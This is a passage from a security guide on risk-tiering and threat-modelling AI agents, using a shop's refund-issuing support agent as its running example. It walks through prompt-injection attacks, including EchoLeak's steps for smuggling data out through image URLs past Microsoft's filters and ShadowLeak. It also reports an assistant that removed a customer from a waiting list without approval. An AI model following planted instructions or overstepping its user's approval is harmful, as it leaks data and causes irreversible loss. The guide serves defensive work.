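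Executives remember a real case more easily than a definition. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. It reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. No attacker was involved. The assistant completed its task in a way the customer had not approved and the booking system did not block.

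A shared vocabulary also improves incident reports. If a support worker writes "the bot acted strangely", security staff have to guess what happened. If the worker writes that an email appears to have made the agent issue a refund, security staff can find the email and check the payment.

### Practising on a system built to fail

Some organisations also train staff by letting them attack a practice system. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise, players receive a token, or flag, when an attack succeeds. OWASP's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) introduces FinBot, an exercise for AI agents, and calls it the "Juice Shop for Agentic AI", after OWASP's deliberately insecure web shop. FinBot simulates a company that uses several agents to register suppliers, detect fraud, process invoices and send messages. The challenges include prompt injection, tool misuse and data theft, and OWASP links them to entries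 in both of its lists.

Players can see how harm spreads between agents. Text that a malicious supplier enters in its own record can reach the agents administrators use and even affect other customers of the platform. Players can also tamper with the description of an outside tool and watch a trusted agent's behaviour change. The support agent is in a similar position, since it too reads strangers' text and can move money.

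*OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026) turns the exercise into a three-hour workshop. Participants trace the agents' decisions, trigger an unauthorised transfer, find the evidence in the event logs and write rules that stop unsafe tool calls. The last two parts are the most useful for people who run systems, because someone who has only learned to break an agent may not know what to change in their own systems. The shop could end such a session by asking the developers to correct the support agent's inventory record, which would give it a result it can check.

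OWASP's announcement doesn't report whether players build safer systems afterwards. Such evidence was already scarce in 2021, when *CyberSecurity Challenges for Software Developer Awareness Training in Industrial Environments* noted that few existing security games had been evaluated for usefulness.

### Whether training changes behaviour

The best evidence on staff training comes from phishing, where researchers can count clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) studied 19,789 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. The organisation randomly assigned them to a control group or one of four kinds of training, and sent each a simulated phishing email about once a month. The training appeared immediately after a person clicked the link.

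Trained employees clicked less often, but only by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wording of the email mattered far more. About 2% of recipients fell for a message about an account login, and 31% fell for one about holiday policy.

The employees also had to take an annual security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently someone had completed it and whether they clicked on a link in an email. On average, 84% of staff were up to date with the course when an email arrived, yet 56% clicked on at least one link during the study.

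One reason for the small effect is that people ignored the material. Over half of the sessions after a click lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later than those who received one and didn't finish. Ho and colleagues point out that people who finished a static page showed no such improvement, which suggests that the exercise itself helped. But answering every question takes more effort than reaching the end of a page, so part of the difference may be that more careful people finished the exercise.

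Earlier studies found similar results. According to Ho and colleagues, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study at another large organisation, found that employees who received training clicked more often than those who received none. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) found a small benefit from training but attributed it to the periodic reminder, since employees rarely read the content.

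Studies of programmers also find a gap between knowing about a risk and acting on it. In *Aware but Unprepared*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 61 students two programming tasks and a coding assistant secretly altered to suggest insecure code. Most of the students had completed a security course, and about half said they distrusted the security of AI-written code. Over 95% of the students accepted the insecure suggestion anyway. The instructions never mentioned security, so the study measured whether students would think of it unprompted. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed developers working with AI assistants, and only two noticed security problems that the task had not mentioned. Only one of the two belonged to the generation that learned to program with AI. Specific knowledge and a habit of asking the assistant about security seemed to matter more than experience, though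 two people are too few to establish that.

How far the phishing results apply to AI security depends on the decision the training is meant to improve. They apply most closely to staff who approve an agent's actions, because these staff also make quick judgements many times a day while focused on other work. They are less relevant to hidden instructions in an email to the support agent, because employees may never read the email. Developers' decisions differ because their effects can outlast the memory of the training. If training persuades one developer to add an ownership check to the refund tool, the check applies to every later request.

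For developers, it may therefore help more to put the reminder where they work. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) tested this idea on AI coding tools. Across 400 AI-generated web applications, adding a fixed paragraph of requirements based on OWASP guidance to the prompt reduced the number of reported security problems by about a third. The tools still chose which outside packages to install, so developers had to check those separately. A design template could similarly remind developers to consider which of an agent's permissions they could remove, but the experiment did not test that.

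### When attendance becomes the result

Attendance at training is easy to count, and the organisation may need the record because organisations that use AI are expected to support their staff's AI literacy under the EU's AI Act. But high attendance is not evidence that the risk has fallen. The shop could show 98% of its staff a slide of the ten LLM entries and still have no owner for its support agent. Its developers might be able to recite "excessive agency" without knowing that the agent's account can refund any order.

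Satisfaction scores have a similar weakness. Testers of *TrainShield* (2026), a browser tool that gives short lessons when something risky happens, rated it about four out of five on average. The ratings show that people liked the lessons and felt more aware, but the study did not measure whether they acted more safely.

Better measures come from the inventory. The head of security can count how many systems that no department had reported turned up in bills or network logs, how many listed owners confirm their role when asked, and how many permissions developers removed after a session. A large company could randomly assign half of its development teams to train in spring and the rest in autumn, then compare how many unnecessary permissions each half removes over the summer. The shop has only one development team, so it can't run that comparison, but it can ask the team the question about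 excessive agency a month after the training and check the answer against the live system.

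## Deciding how much scrutiny each system needs

Most organisations have more AI systems than they can examine closely. If threat modelling, verification and red-team testing take one security engineer six weeks per system, that engineer would need about seven years to cover 60 systems, and many would have changed by then. Organisations therefore need to sort their inventory so that they spend most of their time on the systems that could do the most damage.

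### What makes a system risky

Five factors matter most, and a good inventory record already contains most of what a risk manager needs to judge them.

| Factor | Question | Answer for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Who outside the organisation can put text in front of the model? | Anyone who emails the support address |
| Sensitive data | What could an outsider learn by reading everything the model can read? | Customers' names, addresses and orders |
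| Ability to act | What can the system change, spend or send? | It can refund any order and email anyone |
| Autonomy | Which of those actions take effect without a person's approval? | All of them |
| Reversibility | How soon would someone notice the harm, and could they undo it? | At the end of the month, and perhaps not |

The factors matter most in combination. The warehouse manager's script reads strangers' complaints but only sorts them into folders, so a malicious complaint can do little more than end up in the wrong folder. If the script could also send replies, the same complaint might trick it into revealing another customer's address. A system can also do lasting harm without untrusted input or an attacker, as the gym-booking assistant did.

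The risk manager should judge a system's ability to act by what its account permits, even if the owner intends a narrower use. Reversibility depends partly on how often someone checks what the system has done. If fraudulent refunds cost the shop £2,000 a day, it could lose £60,000 before a monthly check found them, but only about £2,000 before a daily check did.

### Comparing deployment with governance

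The same agent is more dangerous in an organisation that doesn't supervise it. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* includes an Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, first published in June 2026, which compares what an organisation deploys with how well it governs those deployments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) lists six tiers of deployment. The shop examples are illustrative.

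| Tier | What it means | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 Shadow AI | Staff use a tool without the organisation's knowledge or approval | The warehouse manager's script, before the survey found it |
| AT1 Vendor-embedded assistant | The supplier controls the tool completely | A writing assistant in the office software |
| AT2 Platform integrated | An AI platform uses the organisation's data but can't run arbitrary code | A search assistant for internal documents |
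| AT3 Citizen developer agent | Staff set up an agent without writing code, and it acts on real data | An agent that updates stock records |
| AT4 Code-executing agent | The agent writes and runs code with local or cloud privileges | The developers' coding agent |
| AT5 Custom in-house agent | The organisation builds the agent and controls its identity, tools and limits | The support agent |

The governance scale starts at Level 0, where nobody recognises that agents pose distinct risks. At Level 1, the organisation runs pilots without defining how much agents may do on their own. Level 2 requires formal policies, a named owner, logs, periodic monitoring and human approval for high-impact decisions. Level 3 adds live monitoring, a way to pause agents and software that enforces the policies.

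Sources differ on the model's size. Infosecurity Magazine and Saleme's *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* both give six tiers (AT0 to AT5) and four levels (0 to 3). *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026), by the security vendor Cycode, counts nine tiers and five levels, or 45 cells. The larger grid is probably the complete one, because Infosecurity Magazine also says that the deployment axis extends to multi-agent and federated systems, and the governance axis to adaptive automated enforcement. The six tiers it lists don't include those systems, and its four levels stop at continuous oversight.

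The tiers mainly describe who builds and controls a system, so they don't rank systems by possible harm. An in-house agent that can only look up opening hours is AT5, while a coding agent that can delete the customer database is AT4. An organisation still needs the five factors to decide which needs more scrutiny.

#### Placing the support agent

The support agent is AT5 because the shop's own developers built it. The shop has named an owner, as Level 2 requires, but nobody approves refunds and nobody has reviewed the agent's permissions since launch, so Level 1 fits best. Ariel Fogel, who co-led the report, presented the grid in green, yellow and red, with red for deployments that lack the right level of governance. The support agent fits the description of red because it pays out money with no limit and no approval.

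Under the model, the organisation can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until existing controls are enough. The shop's new controls might include live alerts on unusual refunds, a switch that stops payments immediately and credentials that expire after each task. Fogel argues that monitoring has to keep pace with agents, which work much faster than people.

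Reducing autonomy is probably cheaper for a small shop. Suppose the agent issues 200 refunds a day, of which 30 exceed £50. A person could manage to approve those 30, but an attacker could still request many refunds of £49. A daily limit of £500 on automatic refunds would cap that loss. The agent would still be AT5, since the shop built it. The improvement would be on the governance axis, because Level 2 includes human approval for high-impact decisions.

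#### How far to trust the grid

Organisations usually assess themselves, and Saleme objects that the model doesn't cover who validated the result. The shop could write a policy requiring human approval, declare itself at Level 2 and never connect the approval step to the refund tool. An organisation can reduce this problem by asking for evidence of each part of a level. For example, someone outside the development team could attempt a £60 refund on a test order and check whether the agent waits for approval.

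Each system occupies only one of the forty-five cells, so the grid may be manageable even for a busy team. John Sotiropoulos, a board member of OWASP's GenAI Security Project, recommends finding the most advanced agents first, giving priority to the riskiest work, and then deciding whether to invest or constrain. This requires knowing which agents exist, but only 21% of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey kept a real-time inventory of theirs.

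OWASP has published no evidence that organisations in green cells suffer fewer or less serious incidents than those in red ones. The colours represent expert judgement, which is enough to prompt a discussion about an unsupervised agent, but a green cell is a poor reason to skip a test.

### Scoring severity with AIVSS

The grid assigns a system to a category, while OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) scores a single weakness in an agent. AIVSS builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS assessor records how an attacker would reach the flaw and how badly an attack would damage confidentiality, integrity (whether data and actions remain correct) and availability.

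*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes how CVSS version 4.0 converts these answers into a six-digit code and looks up the score in a table of 270 entries. The paper points out that CVSS uses only fixed features of the software. The score therefore doesn't reflect how easily planted instructions could take over an agent or how much more harm several abilities could do together.

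Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version of AIVSS in March. It starts with the CVSS score, B, and adds an uplift, A, for the agent's abilities:

A = (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + A) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, validated ones. Because the uplift fills only part of the gap between B and 10, the result can't exceed 10, and only mitigations can bring it below the CVSS score. OWASP labels scores from 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 or above Critical.

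#### A worked score

One threat is that a stranger emails the support agent and gets a refund on someone else's order. The attack works over the internet, is easy to attempt and needs no account or help from staff. If the assessor rates the damage to integrity as low and finds no other damage, the CVSS score is 6.9. The assessor might then score the ten factors as follows.

| Factor | Score | Reason |
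|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | Pays real refunds without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | Can read and write, but only through a short fixed list of tools |
| Natural language | 1 | The text of an email can lead directly to a payment |
| Context | 0.5 | Decides from one email, a few documents and an order record |
| Non-determinism | 1 | May handle the same email differently each time, with few safeguards |
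| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show its actions but not its reasons |
| Persistence | 0.5 | Remembers only the current email thread |
| Identity | 0 | Always uses the same account |
| Multi-agent interaction | 0 | Works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | Can't change its own prompt or tools |

The factors add up to 5. With a working demonstration of the attack and no effective mitigation, the uplift is 3.1 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 1.5. The AIVSS score is therefore 8.4, which is rated High. Reasonable assessors could disagree about several of the inputs, and some disagreements matter more than others.

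| Change to the assessment | AIVSS score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | High |
| Tools scored 1, because the account can refund any order | 8.6 | High |
| Damage to integrity rated high, which raises CVSS to 8.7 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Partial mitigation | 7.0 | High |
| Partial mitigation, and opacity scored 0 | 6.9 | Medium |
| Strong mitigation | 5.6 | Medium |

The damage rating affects the unmitigated score most. CVSS offers only ratings of none, low and high, so the assessor has to decide whether losing thousands of pounds a day is low or high. A large retailer and a small shop might reasonably disagree, which would put the same weakness in different bands.

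The factors also lower the score surprisingly little for human approval. If a person had to approve every refund, autonomy would drop from 1 to 0, but the score would fall only from 8.4 to 8.1, even though approval could stop most of the fraud. To reflect that benefit, the assessor would also have to count approval as a mitigation or as a change to the CVSS score.

#### How much precision the score supports

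A half-point change in one factor moves an unmitigated score by about 0.05 × (10 − B), so the factors matter most when the underlying flaw looks mild. One of OWASP's examples is a long-running assistant that an attacker gradually steers towards inaccurate answers. Its CVSS score is only 2.1, but factors totalling 6.5 raise the result to 7.1 (High). The assistant gets the full point for self-modification because it updates its own goals. However, OWASP's scoring guide reserves that point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code, and gives half a point to those that can change only their own prompts or settings. With half a point, the assistant would score 6.7 (Medium).

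OWASP warns users not to average scores or rank findings by decimals within a band. It treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, but 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningfully different because they fall in different bands. This advice about decimals is sensible, but it doesn't help with scores near a boundary, where one debatable half-point can change the band. An assessor could instead report the range of bands that reasonable inputs produce, which would be "High to Critical" for the support agent without mitigations.

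AIVSS severity bands don't separate OWASP's ten worked examples very well either. The examples' CVSS scores run from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands, but their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, so seven are Critical and three are High. High scores are expected because the examples illustrate serious risks, but a team whose own findings had similar scores would still have to choose among seven Critical ones.

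An AIVSS score is also hard to interpret without its version number, because the formula has changed. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor total before applying the multipliers. In one attack, planted text misleads a shopping agent before the customer approves a purchase. The attack had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor total of 6.5, which gave it a score of 7.2 in version 0.5. The same inputs give about 9.4 in version 0.8, although one of the ten factors has changed. Under the old formula, being part of an agent could bring a flaw's score below its CVSS score, which the new formula prevents.

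Some of the uncertainty comes from CVSS itself. AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, and Lakera, an AI security company, notes that CVSS scores vary with the analyst. Ratings also depend on the scale used. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats to language-model systems with CVSS 3.1 and an older OWASP method. Six of the threats were rated Critical under the OWASP method, but none were under CVSS.

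Incident data could replace some of this judgement. *CORTEX* (2025) proposes a risk score that estimates likelihood from how often each kind of failure appears in the AI Incident Database. But public databases miss many incidents, and some categories contain too few to compare reliably. For example, *CORTEX* found ten incidents of one kind of failure in human oversight and three of another.

Defenders of AIVSS can reply that assessors have to use judgement when the risk depends on how each organisation uses an agent. Spektion, a security company, sees an advantage in letting organisations score the AI-specific part themselves, since most public scores are the same for everyone. Assessors also have to write down their reasons when they score the ten factors, so a colleague can challenge the half-point for tools without redoing the whole assessment.

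OWASP has published no comparison of the scores with later incidents, so it is unclear whether they predict harm. It calls the 0.67 for strong mitigation a provisional value that its designers agreed on, and it plans to adjust the figure as organisations report results. A useful first test would have ten assessors score the same agent separately to see how often they choose the same band. A second could check whether red teams succeed more often, or do more damage, where the scores are higher.

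### A rule for choosing the path

OWASP suggests that a committee use AIVSS scores and its own judgement to classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk, which determines how much testing the agent gets. However, each AIVSS score applies to a specific weakness, and the organisation may not know a system's weaknesses until it has built a threat model. It makes more sense to sort systems by the five factors and use AIVSS later to rank the weaknesses found. OWASP is also developing a method based on decision trees to complement the scores.

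A simple rule needs only three paths.

| Path | Which systems | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Could cause serious harm that is hard to undo before a person can step in | Full threat model, independent control verification and red-team testing |
| Standard | Everything else | Short threat-modelling session and checks on the main controls |
| Light | No untrusted input, no sensitive data and no ability to act | Inventory entry, basic settings check and yearly review |

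Leaking sensitive data counts as serious harm because the leak cannot be undone once a stranger has read the document. When the answer to a question is unknown, the risk manager should assume the riskier answer until someone finds out.

| System | Deciding fact | Path |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Pays refunds and sends email without approval | Deep |
| Coding agent with access to the live customer database | Could delete or leak records | Deep |
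| Office assistant that reads staff email | The supplier hasn't said whether it can send data out | Deep until the supplier answers |
| Warehouse script | Reads strangers' text and customers' addresses, but only sorts complaints | Standard |
| Marketing tool | Drafts copy from public product details, and an editor publishes it | Light |

A system can move to a different path when it changes. OWASP recommends reassessing agents at regular intervals and after a material change, such as a new tool, model or memory store. If the warehouse manager lets the script reply to customers, the script belongs on the deep path from that day.

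The risk manager can check the sorting by giving a standard review to a random sample of light-path systems. If 4 of 40 are on the wrong path, a sample of ten has about a 70% chance of including at least one of them. Finding one is a good reason to check the other 30.

If too many systems are on the deep path, removing permissions may be quicker than hiring more testers. The shop could require approval for every refund, but its agent would stay on the deep path because it could still email one customer's address to another. To move it to the standard path, the developers would also have to restrict which orders it can look up, or have a person approve its replies.

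## Threat modelling a specific system

The support agent is on the deep path, so the shop now needs a full threat model of it. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to the threats that agents face, organises the work around four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by a group of practitioners: what is the team working on, how could it fail, how will the team respond, and is the result good enough? Most of the effort in this stage goes into describing the system and finding the threats, because responding means choosing controls, and judging the result depends partly on testing.

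### Describing the agent and its data flows

Threat modelling usually starts with a data flow diagram, a drawing of a system's parts and the data that moves between them. For a system as small as the support agent, a written list works just as well.

The inventory record already lists the agent's data, tools and permissions, so the team mainly has to add how the parts connect. The agent program runs on the shop's server. It sends each email, with passages from the internal documents, to the language model on the supplier's servers, and carries out the tool calls the model requests. Twelve employees can edit the documents, and support staff can read each conversation in their web browser. A log records every tool call, but not the text that led to it.

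Reading the code with the developers adds three facts. The refund tool doesn't check that the sender owns the order, which settles the open question in the record. It can also issue refunds as vouchers, which the agent emails to whoever wrote in. Order numbers run in sequence, so a stranger can guess a valid one. The voucher option matters most, because a thief would gain nothing from a refund to the card used for the order.

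The next table lists the data flows. The LLM numbers are those of the 2026 edition.

| Data flow | Trust boundary | List entries to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Email from customers to the agent program | Text from anyone enters the shop's system | LLM01, LLM06, ASI01 |
| Passages from internal documents to the agent program | Text that twelve people can edit joins the model's input | LLM09, ASI06 |
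| Order records to the agent program | Private data joins text from strangers | LLM02 |
| Input to the supplier's model, and output back | Customer data leaves the shop, and a stranger may have influenced what returns | LLM02, LLM04 |
| Refund requests from the model to the refund tool and payment company | Model output turns into money | LLM03, ASI02, ASI03 |
| Replies from the model to the email tool and recipient | Text goes out under the shop's name | LLM02, LLM07 |
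| Conversations to the staff screen, and image requests from there to the web | Opening a message can send a request to an outside computer | LLM10 |
| Tool calls to the log | None, but staff will rely on the log after an incident | None |

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that the organisation trusts to different degrees. The boundary between the model and its tools, such as the refund tool, needs the most attention because a stranger's email can influence the model's output. Many people would miss this boundary because they would draw only one, around the shop's own computers, and treat everything inside it as safe.

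The staff screen's image requests are the easiest flow to overlook, because nobody at the shop designed the screen to send data anywhere.

### Going through the lists

The team then lists its assets, the things it wants to protect. The shop's assets include its money, its customers' personal data and its ability to answer email on time. Its reputation also needs protecting, because the agent can email anyone from a genuine company address.

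The most likely attackers are a stranger with an email account, a customer who lies, and an employee who can edit the documents (or someone who has taken over that employee's account). The threat model should also include failures that need no attacker, such as the agent misreading the returns policy.

Eight flows and twenty list entries make 160 combinations, most of which are pointless to consider. OWASP's shortcut is to ask six questions about the agent, each of which leads to a group of threats.

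1. Does the agent work out its own steps towards a goal? The support agent does, so an attacker might redirect it.
2. Does it rely on stored memory? It remembers only the current email thread, but the document store can mislead it in much the same way.
3. Does it act through tools? It does, and this is where most of the money is at risk.
4. Does it rely on authentication? Only weakly, since it recognises customers by their email address.
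5. Does it need people to do its job? Staff can read its replies, but nobody approves them.
6. Does it work with other agents? It doesn't.

Because of the last answer, the team can drop ASI07, insecure communication between agents. It should record the reason and what change would make the entry relevant again. For example, the entry would matter if the courier company introduced an agent that confirms returned parcels, because the support agent would then have to decide whether to rely on its confirmations.

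The remaining entries lead to specific threats. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti) suggests that a useful description identifies the design flaw and a remedy, argues why the threat matters, and fits the system being modelled. The table below replaces the remedy with a testable statement, which is a sentence about the system that a tester can show to be true or false.

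| Threat | Entry point | Precondition | Steps | Harm | List entry | Testable statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen refund | Email | No ownership check; vouchers go to the sender | A stranger quotes a guessed order number and persuades the agent to send a voucher | Up to thousands of pounds a day | LLM01, LLM03, ASI03 | The refund tool refuses unless the sender has proved that they own the order |
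| Leaked address | Email | The agent can look up any order | A stranger gets the agent to find someone's order and quote the delivery address | Disclosure that nobody can undo | LLM01, LLM02 | In a conversation with test customer A, the look-up tool returns nothing about customer B |
| False returns policy | Document store | Twelve people can edit documents without review | Someone adds a false rule, and the agent applies it to later requests | Wrong refunds until someone notices | LLM09, ASI06 | A policy edit reaches the agent only after a second person approves it |
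| Leak through the staff screen | Email | The screen loads images from any website | Planted text makes the agent put customer data in an image's web address, and a worker opens the message | Disclosure without any visible sign | LLM01, LLM10 | Opening any message on the staff screen sends no request to an outside website |
| Flooded inbox | Email | No limit on model use | Someone sends thousands of long emails, each of which triggers several tool calls | A large bill and late replies | LLM06 | Model spending stops at the daily limit and staff receive an alert |
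| Repeated false claims | Email | The agent remembers only the current thread | A customer says that one parcel after another never arrived | A steady loss that looks like normal business | None | A third such claim from one delivery address within 90 days waits for a person |

An attacker might not need prompt injection to steal the refund. A stranger's email can quote a valid order number without containing any planted instructions, so a filter that looks for them could miss the attack. The attack requires only an email account and a guessed order number, so the shop can fill in the likelihood it left blank in its risk register as high. At an average of £40 a voucher, fifty successful emails a day would cost the shop £2,000.

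None of the lists included the threat of customers repeatedly making false refund claims. A list of AI risks has little reason to mention this kind of fraud, which is older than language models and works even when the model behaves correctly. The agent receives a plausible complaint, applies the policy and pays the refund. A support worker thought of the threat because the staff who used to handle refunds recognised certain addresses, which the agent can't do.

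### What STRIDE adds and misses

STRIDE is an older method that Microsoft uses in its development process. Its name is the initials of six types of threat. An analyst considers whether each type could affect each part or data flow, which means 48 questions for the shop's eight flows.

| Type | Meaning | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A thief forges a customer's address on an email |
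| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters the returns policy |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | Staff can't tell which email led to a refund |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of email delays genuine customers |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that one should not have | A stranger gets the use of the agent's refund account |

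Considering spoofing and repudiation improves the shop's threat model. To prevent stolen refunds, the testable statement requires proof of ownership, such as a login or a code sent to the customer's registered address. Comparing the sender's address with the one on the order is not enough, because the sender's address could be forged. Repudiation draws attention to the log, for which the two AI lists suggested nothing. If a refund turns out to be fraudulent, staff will need to know which email caused it.

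The method works less well for prompt injection. An analyst who examines the flow of email into the agent program may find nothing wrong, because the sender uses their own address, nobody alters the message on its way, and the inbox only receives data, so it doesn't seem able to disclose any. The harm appears several steps later, when the agent sends a reply or pays a refund. An analyst who considers one flow at a time can miss the connection unless they already know that a model may treat an email as an instruction. STRIDE also has no category that clearly fits an agent that misreads the returns policy when no attacker is involved.

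In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) ran Microsoft's STRIDE-based Threat Modeling Tool on a deliberately insecure banking application. The tool covered every flaw in session management and in code that runs in the browser, but missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support.

This is partly the software's fault, because such tools derive threats from a fixed library. STRIDE's six threat types are broad enough for an expert to fit prompt injection into them, and *LLM in the Middle* does so by redefining each type for language models and attaching OWASP categories. But the analyst then needs another source of knowledge about AI attacks. OWASP similarly says that STRIDE is rooted in traditional vulnerabilities and needs extending for AI.

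### Layers, techniques and threat catalogues

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced one such extension, MAESTRO, for agents. MAESTRO divides the system into seven layers. An analyst looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that pass between layers.

| Layer | At the shop | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | The supplier's language model | Would we notice if the supplier changed it? |
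| Data operations | Email, documents and order records | Who can change what the agent reads? |
| Agent frameworks | The agent program and its tools | What happens if the model requests an action that it shouldn't? |
| Deployment and infrastructure | The server and the agent's passwords | Who else could use those passwords? |
| Evaluation and observability | The log and the monthly refund check | Could fraud continue for weeks without an alert? |
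| Security and compliance | Access rules and data-protection duties | Do the rules for staff also cover the agent? |
| Agent ecosystem | Customers, staff and any outside agents | Who acts on what the agent tells them? |

The false returns policy crosses three layers. Someone changes a document in the data layer, the agent program pays refunds based on it, and the monthly check can't detect the fraud because each refund follows the policy as written. Three specialists who each examined one layer might find nothing seriously wrong.

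MAESTRO's drawback is the amount of work it takes. The shop controls little of the first layer and currently has almost nothing in the seventh except people. OWASP recommends that organisations consider MAESTRO, but its own guide follows no particular method because methods can deter newcomers. Adamov and colleagues didn't include MAESTRO in their comparison, so their results can't show whether its seven layers would have exposed the ten missed flaws.

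MITRE ATLAS is useful once the team has identified a threat and wants to spell out its steps. It groups attack techniques under tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out. The shop can attach AML.T0051, prompt injection, to the first step of both the leaked address and the leak through the staff screen, then look for techniques that match the later steps. However, ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems in general, so the team still has to find out for itself that the shop's order numbers run in sequence.

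OWASP's guide is the best of these sources for examples close to the support agent. It describes 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17, with several scenarios for most of them. In one scenario, an attacker corrupts the refund policies in a customer service application's shared memory, and other agents then rely on them. In another, an attacker gets a customer service agent to extract records of high-value customers and send them out through an automated email system. The T numbers don't match the ASI numbers of the Agentic Top 10. The guide also refers to the 2025 LLM Top 10, so where it links tool misuse to LLM06, the shop should write LLM03:2026.

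The guide also helps a team check its own fixes for new threats. The shop is considering human approval for refunds above £50, which would affect about 30 a day. Threat T10 is an attacker overwhelming the human reviewer. In OWASP's example, an attacker manipulates an expense-claims agent into sending reviewers thousands of minor requests, until they approve a large fraudulent one without reading it. The shop's approver could make the same mistake if 300 requests suddenly arrived in one morning. The threat model will therefore need an entry for T10 as soon as the shop adds the approval step.

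OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies these threats to systems in which several agents work together. The shop doesn't need the guide yet, but it would if the courier's agent began to confirm returns, because the support agent might then pay refunds based on another company's message.

### Keeping private data, untrusted text and a way out apart

Before starting a full threat model, a team can use one rule of thumb to spot a dangerous design. An unsupervised agent should not combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

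An attacker who wants to steal data through an agent needs three things: untrusted content to carry the instructions, private data to steal, and an outward channel to send it through. Removing any one of them blocks the theft, even if the model follows every malicious instruction it reads. This approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on detecting prompt injection, which no filter does perfectly.

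The support agent has all three properties. It has to read untrusted email from strangers and send replies, so the shop can more easily restrict the agent's access to private data. If the look-up tool returned only orders that the sender had proved to be theirs, a malicious email could make the agent reveal only what the sender was already entitled to see.

Teams often underestimate how many ways data can leave a system. An agent without an email tool can still leak data through a link that a user clicks, an image that a browser loads or, in one of OWASP's examples, a calendar invitation that it sends to the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes one such flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent search a user's Gmail account and visit a web address containing the results.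 The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser or in the monitoring on an employer's computers. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it against real victims.

Splitting the work between two agents doesn't necessarily satisfy the rule. Suppose the shop used one agent to read email and another to look up orders and reply. If the first agent passed a free-text summary to the second, the summary could include instructions planted in an email, and the combined system would again have all three properties. If the first agent could pass on only an order number and one of five fixed reasons for the customer's email, it could not pass on an instruction.

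The rule also covers only data theft. To steal a refund, an attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted content and can pay out money, but no private data has to leave the shop. An agent that satisfies the rule could still delete a database or refund every order, so the rule is a quick first check and the shop also needs the rest of the threat model.

### Tracing EchoLeak

These properties came together in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read a user's email and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published details in June. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers.

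*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public information. The attacker had no account in the victim's organisation and could only send an email. The data then moved as follows.

1. An employee received the email, which looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about internal matters. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and placed both in the model's input.
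3. The model followed the instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically, so the request carried the data out through an approved Microsoft service to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. Microsoft had three defences along this path: a classifier for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a limit on the websites from which the page could load content. The attack got past all three. It got past the limit on websites because an approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request.

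*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS severity score of 9.3 (Critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (High). Both said an attacker could exploit it over the network without an account or any action by the user.

A team would probably have found the danger fastest with the three-property rule, because Copilot read private files and outsiders' email, and its answers could trigger requests to the web. But the team would have noticed the third property only if its diagram showed the image request as a data flow. Otherwise, the answer would seem to stop at the employee's screen. With that flow on the diagram, a STRIDE analyst could have found information disclosure there, and might also have asked what else the approved Microsoft service could fetch, a familiar problem in web security.

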